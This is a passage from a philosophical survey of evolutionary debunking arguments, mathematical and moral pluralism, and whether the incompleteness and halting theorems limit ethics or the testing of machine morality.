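*Morality and Mathematics* (Clarke-Doane 2012) argues that the evolutionary challenge is as much a problem for mathematical realism as for moral realism. Many of the philosophers who use evolution against moral realism disagree. Richard Joyce, for example, says he would consider his argument refuted if it also showed that we are not justified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2. He thinks mathematics differs from morality because any explanation of how this belief helped our ancestors survive has to assume that it is true.

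Suppose one lion is to the left of some bushes and one is to the right. A creature hiding in the bushes believes that 1 + 1 = 2 and stays where it is. A second creature believes that 1 + 1 = 0, walks out and gets eaten. The first creature seems to have survived because 1 + 1 really is 2.

In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane says this confuses arithmetic with logic. On a realist reading, "1 + 1 = 2" is about numbers, but the fact that mattered to the creatures was about lions. If there is exactly one lion on the left and exactly one on the right, and no lion is in both places, then there are exactly two lions. We can express "exactly one" and "exactly two" without mentioning numbers, as Field does, and the whole statement is then a truth of first-order logic, the logic of words like "and", "not", "all" and "some". So even someone who thinks there are no numbers can explain why the second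 creature got eaten.

Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong object that this explanation isn't general enough. The belief that 1 + 1 = 2 was useful for dealing with cliffs as well as lions, so a logical truth about lions doesn't explain why it was useful in general.

Clarke-Doane suggests ways to make the explanation general. One is to use second-order logic, which lets us talk about all properties at once: whatever properties F, G and H are, if exactly one F is G, exactly one F is H, and nothing is both G and H, then exactly two Fs are G or H. He admits that many philosophers find knowledge of second-order logic about as mysterious as knowledge of arithmetic. Another is to use a template with blanks for F, G and H that gives a truth of first-order logic whenever we fill in the blanks. This avoids the mystery but gives a separate explanation for each case. Someone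 who wants a single explanation of why the belief is useful may still prefer to appeal to arithmetic.

Clarke-Doane also has a reply that doesn't depend on the lions. If the best explanation of our arithmetical beliefs implies that they are true, this might help to justify them, but it wouldn't explain why they are reliable. Every explanation implies every truth of logic. So if implying that beliefs are true were enough to explain their reliability, it would be trivial to explain why our beliefs about logic are reliable, which it isn't.

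### Whether we could easily have been wrong

Clarke-Doane considers two ways to ask more precisely whether a belief is true only by luck. A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it had it been false, and safe if we could not easily have been wrong about the matter.

Most philosophers think that 1 + 1 could not have equaled anything but 2. On the standard theory, a sentence like "if it had been the case that …, then …" is automatically true when its first half is impossible. So "if 1 + 1 had not equaled 2, we wouldn't have believed that it did" is trivially true, and our belief that 1 + 1 = 2 counts as sensitive.

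Michael Ruse argued that moral beliefs are not sensitive to the truth, meaning that we would hold them even if they were false. He imagined two worlds that are identical except that only one has an objective morality, and said that people in both would think and act in exactly the same way. But philosophers widely suppose that basic moral principles are necessarily true if they are true at all. If it is wrong to cause agony for one's own amusement, it could not have been right. Our belief that it is wrong is then trivially sensitive, like our belief that 1 + 1 = 2, because neither could have been false.

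We could discount trivial passes and ask what we would have believed if the moral and mathematical truths had been different. Both kinds of belief then fail the test, since we would presumably have believed the same things anyway. But beliefs about furniture fail it too. If atoms arranged in the shape of a chair had failed to make up a chair, we would still have believed there was a chair. Clarke-Doane concludes that beliefs can fail this version of the test without being undermined.

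Safety is more informative. If a truth could not have been different, then we could easily have been wrong about it only if we could easily have believed something else. It is hard to see how our ancestors could have come to believe that 1 + 1 = 0, since that mistake would have made them less likely to survive. Similarly, if evolution made it almost inevitable that people would condemn causing agony for fun, then we could not easily have approved of it. Clarke-Doane points out that evolutionary explanations are compatible with this and sometimes even suggest it, though he does not claim that evolution did make it inevitable. These explanations therefore don't by themselves give us a reason to think that our basic moral beliefs are unsafe.

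This defence works best for the most obvious moral claims. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, the order in which philosophers read the trolley cases affected their judgments about diverting the trolley, so at least some of them could easily have reached a different verdict. Clarke-Doane thinks mathematicians could also easily have accepted different axioms of set theory. His solution is pluralism, according to which those other axioms would also have been true.

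He also suggests, more tentatively, that information can undermine a whole class of beliefs only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe, a principle he calls Modal Security. One kind of case seems to count against this principle. Suppose that a man was bound from birth to believe that the thousandth decimal digit of π is 9, for reasons that have nothing to do with π. The digit is 9. It could not have been different, and he could not easily have believed anything else, so his belief is sensitive and safe. But if he learned where the belief came from, he would surely have a reason to check it.

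*Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence* (Faraci 2019) develops an explanation-based alternative to tests like these. On such an account, the man's belief is a matter of luck because nothing connects it with the digit. Berry, in *Coincidence Avoidance and Formulating the Access Problem*, accepts that the usual precise versions of Field's challenge are too easy to answer. She recommends returning to his informal idea that we should avoid theories that require belief in huge coincidences.

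### Berry's argument that mathematics has a better answer

In *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt*, Sharon Berry (2018) argues that mathematical realists can explain their reliability in a way that moral realists can't. Berry starts from mathematicians' freedom to choose what to study. They could, for example, study a version of the natural numbers in which any sum that would normally be 17 is 13 instead, so that 8 + 9 = 13. This system would have little use, but their claims about it would be just as true as our claims about the ordinary numbers.

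On Berry's view, mathematicians therefore need to describe a logically coherent structure and work out what follows from the description, but they don't need luck to pick the right one. Once they have chosen the ordinary natural numbers, each question about them has one right answer, even if no proof can settle it. Explaining why mathematicians are reliable then comes down to explaining how people can tell what is coherent.

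Berry thinks people could learn from ordinary life which patterns are possible. Sometimes we see that a pattern is possible because it occurs. If someone doubts whether three relations could hold among people in a certain way, we might show her that friendship, being a nephew and having served together in the army hold in that way among the Swedish royal family. We can also learn that some patterns are impossible. If an ice cream parlour offers three toppings, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, so nine customers can never all choose different ones. Similarly, three coins never land in a ninth combination of heads and tails. It is much simpler to conclude that a ninth combination is incoherent than to suppose that there are separate laws for toppings, coins and planets.

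People can then extend these principles to larger collections, much as scientists generalise beyond what they have observed. Our beliefs about very large infinite sets are fewer and less confident than our beliefs about small numbers, as we would expect on Berry's account. Unlike Quine, she does not assume that science uses every part of mathematics, or even that it needs mathematics today. It is enough that our ancestors found it useful to know which patterns were possible.

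Moral realists can't explain their reliability in this way, because they don't think people are free to choose a morality. According to what Berry calls the Disagreement Thesis, if two communities use the word "permissible" to guide their actions and to decide whom to blame, but apply it to different acts, then they really disagree, and at most one of them is right. A moral code can be coherent and still be wrong, so moral realists have to explain how people found the right code among the coherent ones, as well as how they avoid contradictions.

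Followers of Immanuel Kant might reply that immoral people are incoherent in a practical sense. Berry finds this much more controversial than her view of mathematics. Hume described a "sensible knave", who generally keeps the rules but breaks them when he can gain by it, and such a person could seemingly be perfectly coherent. T. M. Scanlon treats reasons for action as fundamental, and a moral realist might say that we have a general ability to detect such reasons. Berry answers that evolution could easily have made people good at finding the means to their ends, but it is much less clear why this would also make them good at detecting how they ought to treat others.

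Berry's argument has some gaps. We can learn about particular things and their properties from the toppings and coins, but she also needs second-order logic to single out the natural numbers. She sketches how people could learn about it from facts such as which groups of cats someone could paint white, and admits that the details aren't trivial. Her mathematical realism is also permissive, which matters because someone who believes in just one true universe of sets, and thinks that axioms which fail to describe it are false, has to explain how mathematicians found the right axioms. That person is not much better off than a moral realist. Berry claims only to show that philosophers can reasonably reject moral realism because of the reliability challenge while accepting mathematical realism. She allows that someone may still find a different explanation that works for ethics.

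Clarke-Doane has since moved closer to Berry's view of mathematics. Berry notes in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review* that Clarke-Doane used to question whether the challenge to moral realism was legitimate, but now allows that there may be a real challenge to both moral and mathematical realism. He also thinks that pluralism can answer the challenge for mathematics but can't rescue traditional moral realism. They still disagree about whether someone who gives up traditional moral realism could use a pluralist answer in ethics. *Metaethical Deflationism, Access Worries and Motivationally Grasped Oughts* (Berry, 2024) responds to the worry that the connection between "ought" and action rules this out.

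Neither of them thinks that a traditional moral realist can explain why her moral beliefs are reliable by saying that if she had held different ones, those would have been true too. She needs another explanation of how people came to have the right moral beliefs, or a good argument that she doesn't need one.

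## When rival systems can all be true

Unlike traditional moral realists, geometers can say that if they had held different beliefs, those beliefs would have been true too. In Euclid's version of the Parallel Postulate, if two lines cross a third and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180°, the two lines eventually meet on that side. Mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to derive this from Euclid's other axioms, and in the nineteenth century they found that it cannot be derived from them.

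One way to see why is to draw a circle and reinterpret the words of geometry. Let "point" mean a point inside the circle, and let "line" mean a straight chord without its ends. Given a chord and a point not on it, many chords pass through the point without meeting the first one, because they would cross it only outside the circle, if at all. So the postulate is false of chords. But with suitable definitions of distance and angle, Euclid's other axioms are all true of them. The other axioms therefore cannot imply the postulate, since anything they imply is also true of chords. They cannot refute it either, since it is true along with them in the ordinary plane. Mathematicians call such a statement independent of the axioms.

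Lines in the hyperbolic plane behave like these chords, so people who disagree about the parallel postulate may be describing different planes. According to Clarke-Doane in *Objectivity and Evaluation*, someone who kept asking whether lines are really Euclidean would learn only what she meant by "line".

He defines pluralism about a subject as the view that there are many concepts of the relevant kind, each true of something independently of human minds and languages. Pluralism about geometry is hardly controversial, but pluralism about sets is much more radical because it affects every branch of mathematics that relies on set theory.

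### The Axiom of Choice

According to the Axiom of Choice, for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. Russell illustrated this with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. We can pick a shoe from each pair by a rule, such as taking the left one. The socks in a pair are exactly alike, so we have no such rule and need the axiom to guarantee a set with one sock from each pair.

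In 1938 Gödel showed that if the other standard axioms, ZF, are consistent, they remain consistent when we add Choice. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they also remain consistent when we instead add the claim that Choice is false. He used a method called forcing, which builds new models of set theory by adding sets to old ones. Together, the two results show that Choice is independent of ZF, meaning that if ZF is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute Choice.

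This affects ordinary algebra. A vector space is a collection of things, such as arrows, that we can add together and stretch. A basis is a minimal set of them from which we can build all the others. In the plane, an arrow pointing north and one pointing east form a basis. Given ZF, Choice is equivalent to the claim that every vector space has a basis. In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane treats this claim like the Parallel Postulate: it is true of sets, but there may also be "shmets", which resemble sets except that Choice is false of them.

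Independence alone does not establish pluralism. Someone who believes in a single universe of sets can say that Choice is either true or false there, and that ZF is too weak to prove or refute it. But Cohen's work made pluralism attractive. Clarke-Doane quotes John Bell, who wrote in 1981 that the new models had encouraged a "relativistic" attitude, in which mathematicians choose a model that suits their purpose and treat no universe as absolute.

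### Making the target bigger

The main philosophical argument for pluralism is that it answers the reliability challenge even if set theorists could easily have accepted different axioms. Jc Beall's advice to anyone who has trouble hitting the target is to "just make your target bigger", and pluralism does this by counting more systems of axioms as true. Joel David Hamkins considers the principle that a smaller set always has fewer subsets. The usual axioms neither prove nor refute this, but he thinks mathematicians could have come to regard it as basic and to find any model that violates it strange. If there are many universes of sets, their beliefs would still have been true, but of a different universe.

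This works only if there are enough universes. Adding only one where some sets contain themselves would not help people who accepted the unusual set theory that Quine proposed in 1937. Clarke-Doane adds that what people mean must also depend on what they accept. The axiom of choice cannot be both true and false of sets, so someone who had rejected it would have spoken truly only if she had meant shmets by "set".

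Clarke-Doane makes an exception for arithmetic, holding that at least some arithmetical questions have unique right answers. Pluralists usually say that every consistent theory is true of something, so they need there to be a fact about which theories are consistent. But a claim that a theory is consistent is, in effect, a claim about the natural numbers. We can assign a number to every possible proof, and the theory is consistent if no number belongs to a proof of a contradiction. If a system with a false axiom about consistency, like the one in his reply to Carroll, described the numbers as well as any other, there would be no single fact about which theories are consistent, and pluralists could not say which theories they think are true.

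The exception is reasonable, but pluralists then have to explain arithmetical knowledge in some other way. The example of the creatures hiding from lions may explain why we could not easily have believed that 1 + 1 = 0, but it does not explain how we could know that ZF will never produce a contradiction. Pluralists therefore also need Berry's account of how people learn what is coherent.

### Franklin's case for a single mathematics

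Franklin thinks the Parallel Postulate is a poor model for the rest of mathematics. On his view, "the plane has a finite number of points" is neither true nor false until someone says which plane they mean. It is true of a certain geometry with seven points and false of Euclid's. The Parallel Postulate is incomplete in the same way, and it is true once we specify the Euclidean plane. Set theory is different because its intended subject is sets, and people who assert the Axiom of Choice mean that it is true of sets.

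Pluralists can accept the first point, since they agree that a fully specified claim has one answer. They can reply to the second that intending to talk about sets does not pick out one universe if many fit everything we mean by "set". Franklin is right that the existence of these other universes is controversial, but he also allows that there may be no very large sets, or that we know nothing about them if there are. He therefore offers little support for the view that we know the one true set theory.

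His better argument is that most mathematics doesn't depend on these disputes. The city of Königsberg had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and Leonhard Euler proved that no walk could cross every bridge exactly once. A walker uses two bridges whenever she enters an area and leaves, so only the areas where she starts and finishes can have an odd number of bridges, but all four areas in Königsberg did. The proof applies to physical bridges and does not use the Axiom of Choice. Clarke-Doane can agree, because he makes an exception for arithmetic. They disagree mainly about which part of mathematics we should compare with ethics.

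### A promise against a larger benefit

Suppose Nora has promised to repay a friend £500 today. The friend is rich and would hardly miss it. If Nora gave the money to a clinic instead, it would do ten times as much good, even allowing for the broken promise. Consider two properties that an act can have:

- An act is right₁ if no available alternative would do more good overall.
- An act is right₂ if it keeps the agent's promises, or if keeping them would be disastrous and it prevents the disaster.

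Donating is right₁ and repaying is right₂. Both properties are real, since donating would do more good and repaying would keep the promise. A moral pluralist adds that morality is no more about one property than the other.

In geometry that would settle the question, but Nora still has to decide what to do with her £500. Giving half to each would be a third option, which she would have to choose over the other two. Even if she learned that most English speakers mean right₁ by "right", she could still wonder whether to repay her friend.

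Moral pluralism is in one way easier to accept than pluralism about sets, because it requires extra properties but no extra objects. Moral claims are about people and acts, which everyone already believes exist. Clarke-Doane argues that several well-known realists are committed to moral pluralism, perhaps without noticing. Scanlon, for example, accepts any coherent way of talking that does not conflict with other subjects such as science, and that seems to include talk of both right₁ and right₂.

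### The New Open Question Argument

Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* that someone can know that an act has any descriptive property you like, such as producing the most happiness, and still ask whether it is good. Clarke-Doane's New Open Question Argument extends this to moral properties. Applied to Nora, it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose Nora knows that she ought to donate the money.
2. There is another property, ought*, which resembles ought but favours different acts, and she ought* to repay the money.
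3. If she knows both facts, she can still wonder whether to do what she ought or what she ought* to do. So the two facts together do not settle what to do.
4. If the first fact settled what to do by itself, it would also settle it together with the second.
5. So the fact that she ought to donate does not settle what to do.

The fourth step is modeled on the logical law of weakening, under which anything that follows from A also follows from A and B. Clarke-Doane admits that the law does not strictly apply, because a decision about what to do, unlike a conclusion, cannot be true or false. He also stresses that Nora has not yet made up her mind, so her problem is not weakness of will. Learning what she has most reason to do would not help her either, since there is also a property of being what she has most reason* to do.

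He concludes that no facts, not even moral ones, settle practical questions. This argument underlies his claim about the doctors with one ventilator, who need a single answer because they can do only one thing. If their question were about the facts, and the facts were plentiful, it could have several right answers, as he thinks the question of whether the Axiom of Choice is true does. Following Allan Gibbard, he holds that we answer practical questions by forming something like an intention.

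Nora has to choose because she can do only one thing, but this does not show that one choice is right. Another borrower in the same position might repay the money, and each would have done just one thing. Berry similarly asks why taking a stand should commit us to thinking that our choice is specially fitting. Clarke-Doane can reply that two people who disagree about what Nora is to do cannot end their dispute by distinguishing two senses of "right", as geometers can with "line". This is a real difference from geometry, but it does not show that two people who answer a practical question differently cannot both be right.

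The fourth step is also open to doubt. If "settles" means that a fact gives enough reason to act, learning something new could unsettle the question, as in Dancy's example of the stolen book. To avoid this, Clarke-Doane needs a stronger sense, in which a settled question stays settled whatever else we learn. But a realist may then reject the third step, on the grounds that what Nora ought to do, all things considered, already takes account of everything relevant, so learning what she ought* to do should not reopen the question.

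### Whether the rivals matter

*The Normative Pluriverse* (Eklund 2020) gives an example that supports this reply. Suppose "ought+" applies to everything we ought to do except helping someone cross the street on a Thursday. This property exists, but it gives nobody a reason to hesitate to help on a Thursday. So the argument needs more than the existence of a property that resembles ought. One repair Eklund considers is to require that the rivals themselves be normative.

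Nora's case is harder to dismiss, because many people do put promises before larger benefits. Even so, Berry thinks that when a rival morality makes her hesitate, we should describe her as reconsidering whether she really ought to donate. If Nora calmly says that she ought to donate but has no intention of doing so, and she is not torn or weak-willed, perhaps she does not fully understand "ought".

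In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) answers a similar proposal, that knowing what we ought to do just is settling what to do. If "settles" describes a factual relation, he says, there is also a settle* relation, and we have to choose between them. If it expresses a commitment, then the commitment closes the question, rather than the fact. The first half of this reply is open to Eklund's objection again, since a rival to settling may matter no more than ought+ does. The second half is stronger. Berry avoids a gap between "ought" and action by building an intention into sincere uses of "ought", which is close to what non-cognitivists have always said.

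### McGrath's objections

Sarah McGrath raised two objections in 2025, which Clarke-Doane quotes and answers. She first argues that some facts clearly settle a question that is not itself about facts. For example, she says, knowing what will happen settles what to expect. Clarke-Doane replies that a claim about what will happen implies nothing about what we ought to expect, so it is unclear why it would settle what to expect. Similarly, he argues, someone can accept "P" and "if P, then Q" but still wonder whether to conclude Q, because they doubt the rule that permits the inference. That rule fails in some unusual systems of logic.

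McGrath's example is better than this reply suggests. A person who knows that it will rain already expects rain, so it would be odd for her to wonder whether to expect it. But the example may work only because knowing something involves believing it, and believing that it will rain is much the same as expecting it. For McGrath to get a similar result in ethics, knowing that we ought to do something would have to involve intending to do it, which is Berry's suggestion again.

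Her second objection is that ought may have no rivals. Some philosophers think this about consciousness. They hold that there is no similar property, consciousness*, that a creature could have without being conscious. Clarke-Doane answers that even if moral properties had no rivals, we could ask whether to consult them at all. To decide whether to save a drowning child, he argues, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but not that helping would be good. He says we should still help even if, impossibly, helping were not good.

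Clarke-Doane gives up more with this reply than he acknowledges. Without a rival property, the second step of his argument is false, and the argument from weakening cannot start. He has to rely directly on Simon Blackburn's claim that for any fact there is a question of what to do about it, and that is roughly the claim the realist denies. The drowning child is also an unusually easy case. Nora knows the ordinary facts about the money, the friend and the clinic, but still seems to need to know which of them matters more.

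McGrath suggests that moral theories might have another role. Perhaps they explain why the right decisions are right, while we make those decisions by thinking about the underlying reasons. Linguists likewise write down rules of grammar without aiming to tell people how to talk. Clarke-Doane objects that moral theory would then be no more practical than psychology. Many moral philosophers would find that disappointing, but it would not show that their theories are false.

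### Horwich on the idleness of moral truth

Horwich goes further than Clarke-Doane and suggests that moral truth has no practical importance. In his view, it may matter only which moral beliefs people have, because a belief has the same implications for action whether or not it is true. Clarke-Doane agrees that knowing the moral truth would not settle what to do. He also thinks Horwich's suggestion could explain why moral disagreement persists. If people were looking for moral truth, we might expect them to become agnostic when the evidence was poor. They may instead keep arguing because they want different things to happen.

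Any belief has the same immediate effect on action whether it is true or false. Someone who believes a bridge is safe will walk onto it whether or not it is. The truth matters because the bridge may collapse. A false moral belief may have no such consequence, but a realist can say that it leads people to do wrong, and that this matters in itself. Horwich needs a further argument to show that doing wrong does not matter in itself.

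### Whether one property is privileged

A moral realist might accept that right₁ and right₂ both exist but say that one is metaphysically privileged. Many philosophers think some words match the divisions in nature better than others. For example, a physicist who used the term "electron or teapot" instead of "electron" would miss something even if everything she said was true. Timothy Williamson, who defends moral realism in *Good as Usual* (2025), allows that two communities with different moral words might disagree over whose words are more natural in this sense.

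Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If being natural is not normative, it has no bearing on what to do. In an example he borrows from Eklund, two communities apply the word "tasty" to different foods. The foods that one community likes might all contain a particular chemical element, so that its word picks out a more natural property, but that would not give the community better taste. If being natural is normative, there is also a rival property, being natural*, and we have to decide which of the two to follow.

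The first half of the dilemma is convincing. Right₁ has a simpler definition than right₂, but that would be a foolish reason for Nora to break her promise. The second half again depends on how seriously we should take rivals that anyone can create by adding an asterisk. A realist could say that one property is authoritative and that nothing else deserves attention. But she would then be asserting the disputed point, that some fact settles what to do, and she would still have to explain how we know which property is authoritative.

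### Franklin's ethics of worth

Franklin thinks the fundamental truths of ethics are about worth, such as that persons have equal worth or that an ecosystem is valuable, rather than about what to do. On this view, killing is wrong because the victim's death is an evil. Franklin admits a logical gap between an ecosystem's being valuable and there being a reason not to vandalise it, and another between that reason and anyone's decision. But he thinks that worth bears on reasons and reasons bear on decisions, and that an argument about decisions is therefore not directly relevant to whether there are truths about worth.

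Franklin is right that a truth can matter to a decision without settling it. But a pluralist can raise the same problem about worth. Franklin points out that Plato and Aristotle did not treat persons as equals, and that Singer gives equal weight to interests, including those of animals, rather than to persons. A pluralist could say that these views describe different things, which we could call worth, worth* and worth**. Franklin would answer that only one of them describes what really has worth. But this disagreement weakens his comparison of such truths with arithmetic, because no thinker as careful as Aristotle or Singer denies that 2 + 2 = 4.

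### True beliefs about the wrong property

Pluralists could still argue that moral beliefs are harder to get wrong if rival moral systems can all be true. If Nora's community had always put promises first, its beliefs would have been true of a different property, right₂. Clarke-Doane thinks this only moves the problem from belief to action. Even if we couldn't easily have had false moral beliefs, we could easily have had true beliefs about a different property and acted on those.

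He illustrates the worry by quoting a case of Eklund's. Suppose a powerful group introduced the word "right" for whatever served its own interests, and taught everyone else to admire and promote it. People's beliefs about what is "right" might then all be true, but they would have no good reason to act on them. By contrast, mathematicians who discovered that their word "set" had an equally disreputable history could keep proving theorems about sets.

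If Clarke-Doane is right, moral philosophers cannot rely only on analysing the concepts they inherited. *After Metaethics* (McPherson and Plunkett 2025) describes a growing interest in assessing our normative concepts against possible alternatives. Clarke-Doane's example is responsibility. Even if analysis showed that holding someone responsible implies that she deserves retribution, we could still ask whether to hold people responsible in that sense or in a similar sense that leaves retribution out.

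## Limits of computation and whether they apply to ethics

Even pluralists about sets need some questions of arithmetic, such as whether a given theory is consistent, to have a single right answer. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert set out to formalise mathematics in a way that might yield an algorithm for deciding whether any mathematical statement is true. Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and Alan Turing's work of 1936 ended that programme, according to an Aeon essay on the mechanisation of thought. Some writers now argue that the same results put part of morality beyond the reach of formal systems, or at least of machines.

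### What Gödel proved

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system that meets three conditions:

- The system is consistent.
- A program could list its axioms.
- It includes enough arithmetic, meaning basic facts about adding and multiplying natural numbers.

For every such system, there is a sentence about natural numbers that the system neither proves nor refutes. Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. In *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, Wolchover (2026) refers to a "finite set of rules", but the theorem also covers ZFC, which has infinitely many axioms, because a program could list them.

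All three conditions matter. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it leaves nothing undecided. A system that had every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would be complete, but no program could list its axioms. Some systems with less arithmetic are also complete. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found a complete system for the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication, and Alfred Tarski later found one for the real numbers with both operations.

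1000-Word Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (2024) explains how the proof works. Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He then built a sentence G that is true if and only if no number is the code of a proof of G. If the system proves G, then some number is the code of that proof. The system can confirm this by arithmetic, so it also proves that G is false. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G. No number is then the code of a proof of G, so G is true.

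The second theorem states that no such system can prove its own consistency. With a little more arithmetic, the system can reproduce the argument above and prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its consistency, it could prove G, which we have just seen is impossible.

The logician Jaakko Hintikka, quoted in *Gödel's Theorem*, wrote that the result "casts absolutely no shadow on the notion of truth". G is true, and we have just given a reason to believe it. Gödel proved that no machine can list all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else.

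### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program could check each even number from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, so the program stops only if he was wrong.

Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. The proof is short:

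1. Suppose there were such a program, H.
2. We could use H to write another program, D. When someone gives D the code of a program p, D runs H to find out whether p halts on its own code. If H's verdict is yes, D goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is no, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own code. If H's verdict is that D halts, D loops forever. If H's verdict is that D never halts, D stops. H is wrong either way, so there is no such program.

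The halting problem is therefore undecidable, and Gödel's result is closely related. Suppose a formal system proved only truths and could settle, for every program, whether it halts. Then we could solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until we reached one that settled the case. So for every formal system that proves only truths, some program never halts but the system cannot prove this.

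### From arithmetic to ethics

The philosopher Elad Uzan applies Gödel's work to morality in *The Incompleteness of Ethics*, whose opening appears in (Roughly) Daily's *This incompleteness is all we have*. Uzan compares utilitarians, who derive specific principles from the axiom that we should maximise overall wellbeing, with Newton, who derived predictions from a few laws of motion. He asks whether there could be true ethical propositions that no machine could ever prove. He argues that Gödel's limit has "deep consequences for ethics" and for how people should design AI systems to reason morally.

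Gödel's theorem applies to an ethical theory only if the theory is consistent, has axioms that a program could list, and includes enough arithmetic. Anyone who agrees with McDowell that no set of rules captures what a virtuous person knows will deny that a program could list the axioms of ethics. They will also think that no formal system contains every moral truth, but they can't use Gödel's theorem to show it. An ethical theory also may not need much arithmetic. A utilitarian who compares the outcomes of a few gambles has to add and multiply real numbers, and Tarski's complete system covers that.

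Even if an ethical theory includes ordinary arithmetic, the theorem guarantees only an undecided sentence about numbers, which need not be a moral sentence. For example, a theory could combine the usual axioms of arithmetic with one moral axiom, that every act is permissible. This is a terrible moral theory, but it settles whether each act is permissible, and it is incomplete only because its arithmetic is incomplete.

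Better moral theories may have real gaps. For example, a code that forbids lying but has no rule about cruelty leaves open whether cruelty is wrong. But we can find this gap by reading the code, without Gödel's theorem, and fill it by adding a rule.

Comment's *The Downfall of the Therapeutic* reaches a conclusion similar to Uzan's by a different argument. It claims that any account of what people ought to do assumes something about human nature, so ethics is self-referential and has the problem that Gödel found. But self-reference is usually harmless. A grammar of English can be written in English without being inconsistent or leaving anything out. Gödel's proof needed a sentence about its own provability in a particular system, and a theory of human nature contains nothing like that.

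### A button connected to a program

A better way to connect computation to ethics is to imagine a button that gives a bystander a painful electric shock, but also saves someone's life if a certain program halts. Everyone involved agrees that pressing the button is justified if and only if it saves the life.

Suppose you should press a button if and only if a given program halts. An algorithm that correctly answered "should I press it?" for every program would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. This class of moral questions is therefore undecidable in the strict sense.

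However, the obstacle is factual. The moral principle can be stated in one line and nobody disputes it, but we may be unable to find out whether the program halts, which is a question about mathematics. If we connected the program to a lamp that lights up when the program halts, no algorithm could tell in every case whether the lamp would light up, but the difficulty would come from the halting problem rather than from anything special about lamps.

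Undecidability is also a property of the class of questions as a whole, and we can still answer many of the questions in it. For example, there is a program that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Before November 2026, nobody knew whether to press a button connected to that program. If Alpöge's proof is correct, the program never halts, and pressing the button would only hurt the bystander.

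We can have good reasons to believe something that a formal system cannot prove. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in ZFC and halt only if it finds one. By the second incompleteness theorem, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this program never halts. But set theorists have worked with these axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, which is a good reason to expect that the program will never halt and to act accordingly.

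Someone who doesn't know whether a program halts can also treat the case like any other risk. If she thinks it has a one in a thousand chance of halting, she has to decide whether that chance of saving a life is worth the shock. This may be a hard moral question, but doctors face similar ones when they consider a painful treatment that rarely works.

### Passamonti's drone

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that machines that infer their moral principles from data about people cannot be moral agents. He states moral questions in the form "given an action x, determine whether x has moral property P." He adopts the psychology of Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene, who define moral reasoning as evaluating a judgment for consistency with one's other moral commitments. He therefore also requires x to be consistent with all of the machine's existing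 commitments.

Passamonti's example is a military drone with three commitments: to destroy military targets, to minimise collateral damage and to respect international law. It has locked its course onto an air base when civilians gather nearby. The drone must work out whether to abort, and if it never finishes the calculation, it will strike by default. To rule this out, we might want a separate "Moral Checking Machine" to determine whether the drone will reach a decision. Passamonti argues that Turing's theorem makes such a machine impossible, so we can't guarantee that the drone will always decide. He thinks a moral agent must always be able to decide.

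Even if this argument worked, it would show only that nobody can know in advance whether the drone will answer the question "does x have moral property P?", not that the question is undecidable.

The argument also proves too much, since it would equally show that computers can't reliably recognise primes. Some programs can test whether any number is prime and always finish, even though no checker can tell, for every program someone might write to test for primes, whether it will reach an answer.

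Turing's theorem shows that no single checker can predict, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Passamonti wrongly takes it to mean that, for a given machine and input, nobody can build a second machine that predicts whether the first will halt. In any single case, either a program that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "never halts" makes the right prediction, even if we don't know which. Some individual programs are so versatile that no checker can predict them on every input, but Passamonti would have to show that the drone's program is one of these. He points out that people can't understand what machines like the drone learn from data, but this doesn't show that nobody can predict whether they will halt. A neural network of fixed size may be impossible for anyone to understand, yet it computes each output in a fixed number of steps.

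Engineers also have a simple remedy, a timer that makes the drone abort if it hasn't reached a decision within two seconds. Passamonti could object that a timer doesn't make moral decisions. But a soldier who holds fire because she has run out of time to think is following much the same rule, and we would not usually say she has stopped being a moral agent. The drone in his example is dangerous mainly because its designers made striking the default.

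### Testing whether a machine is moral

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to rule out a general test that determines whether any given program is moral. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property.

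Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem does not settle whether we can decide if a machine is moral, because being moral may not be a semantic trait. He defines a trait as any collection of machines. A trait is semantic if, whenever one machine has it, so does every machine that computes the same thing. Otherwise it is syntactic. Having exactly ten internal states is syntactic, since two machines can compute the same thing with different numbers of states, yet it is easy to check by counting. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to all traits, and it is not necessarily impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is moral.

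Whether being moral is a semantic trait depends on one's moral theory. If only a machine's choices matter, the trait is semantic and Rice's theorem applies. If it also matters how the machine reaches its choices, as a follower of Kant might say, two machines could make all the same choices while only one was moral. Speed can matter too, and it isn't a semantic trait. A self-driving ambulance that chooses the right hospital an hour too late gives the same output as one that chooses it immediately.

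A trait that Rice's theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable for some other reason. But many practical tests are possible. If we have a list of a thousand situations with the acceptable choices in each, we can run a machine for up to a million steps on each situation and check whether it makes an acceptable choice. Engineers can also avoid the general problem by building one machine and proving something about it, since Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from assessing a particular program.

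### Whether people can do better

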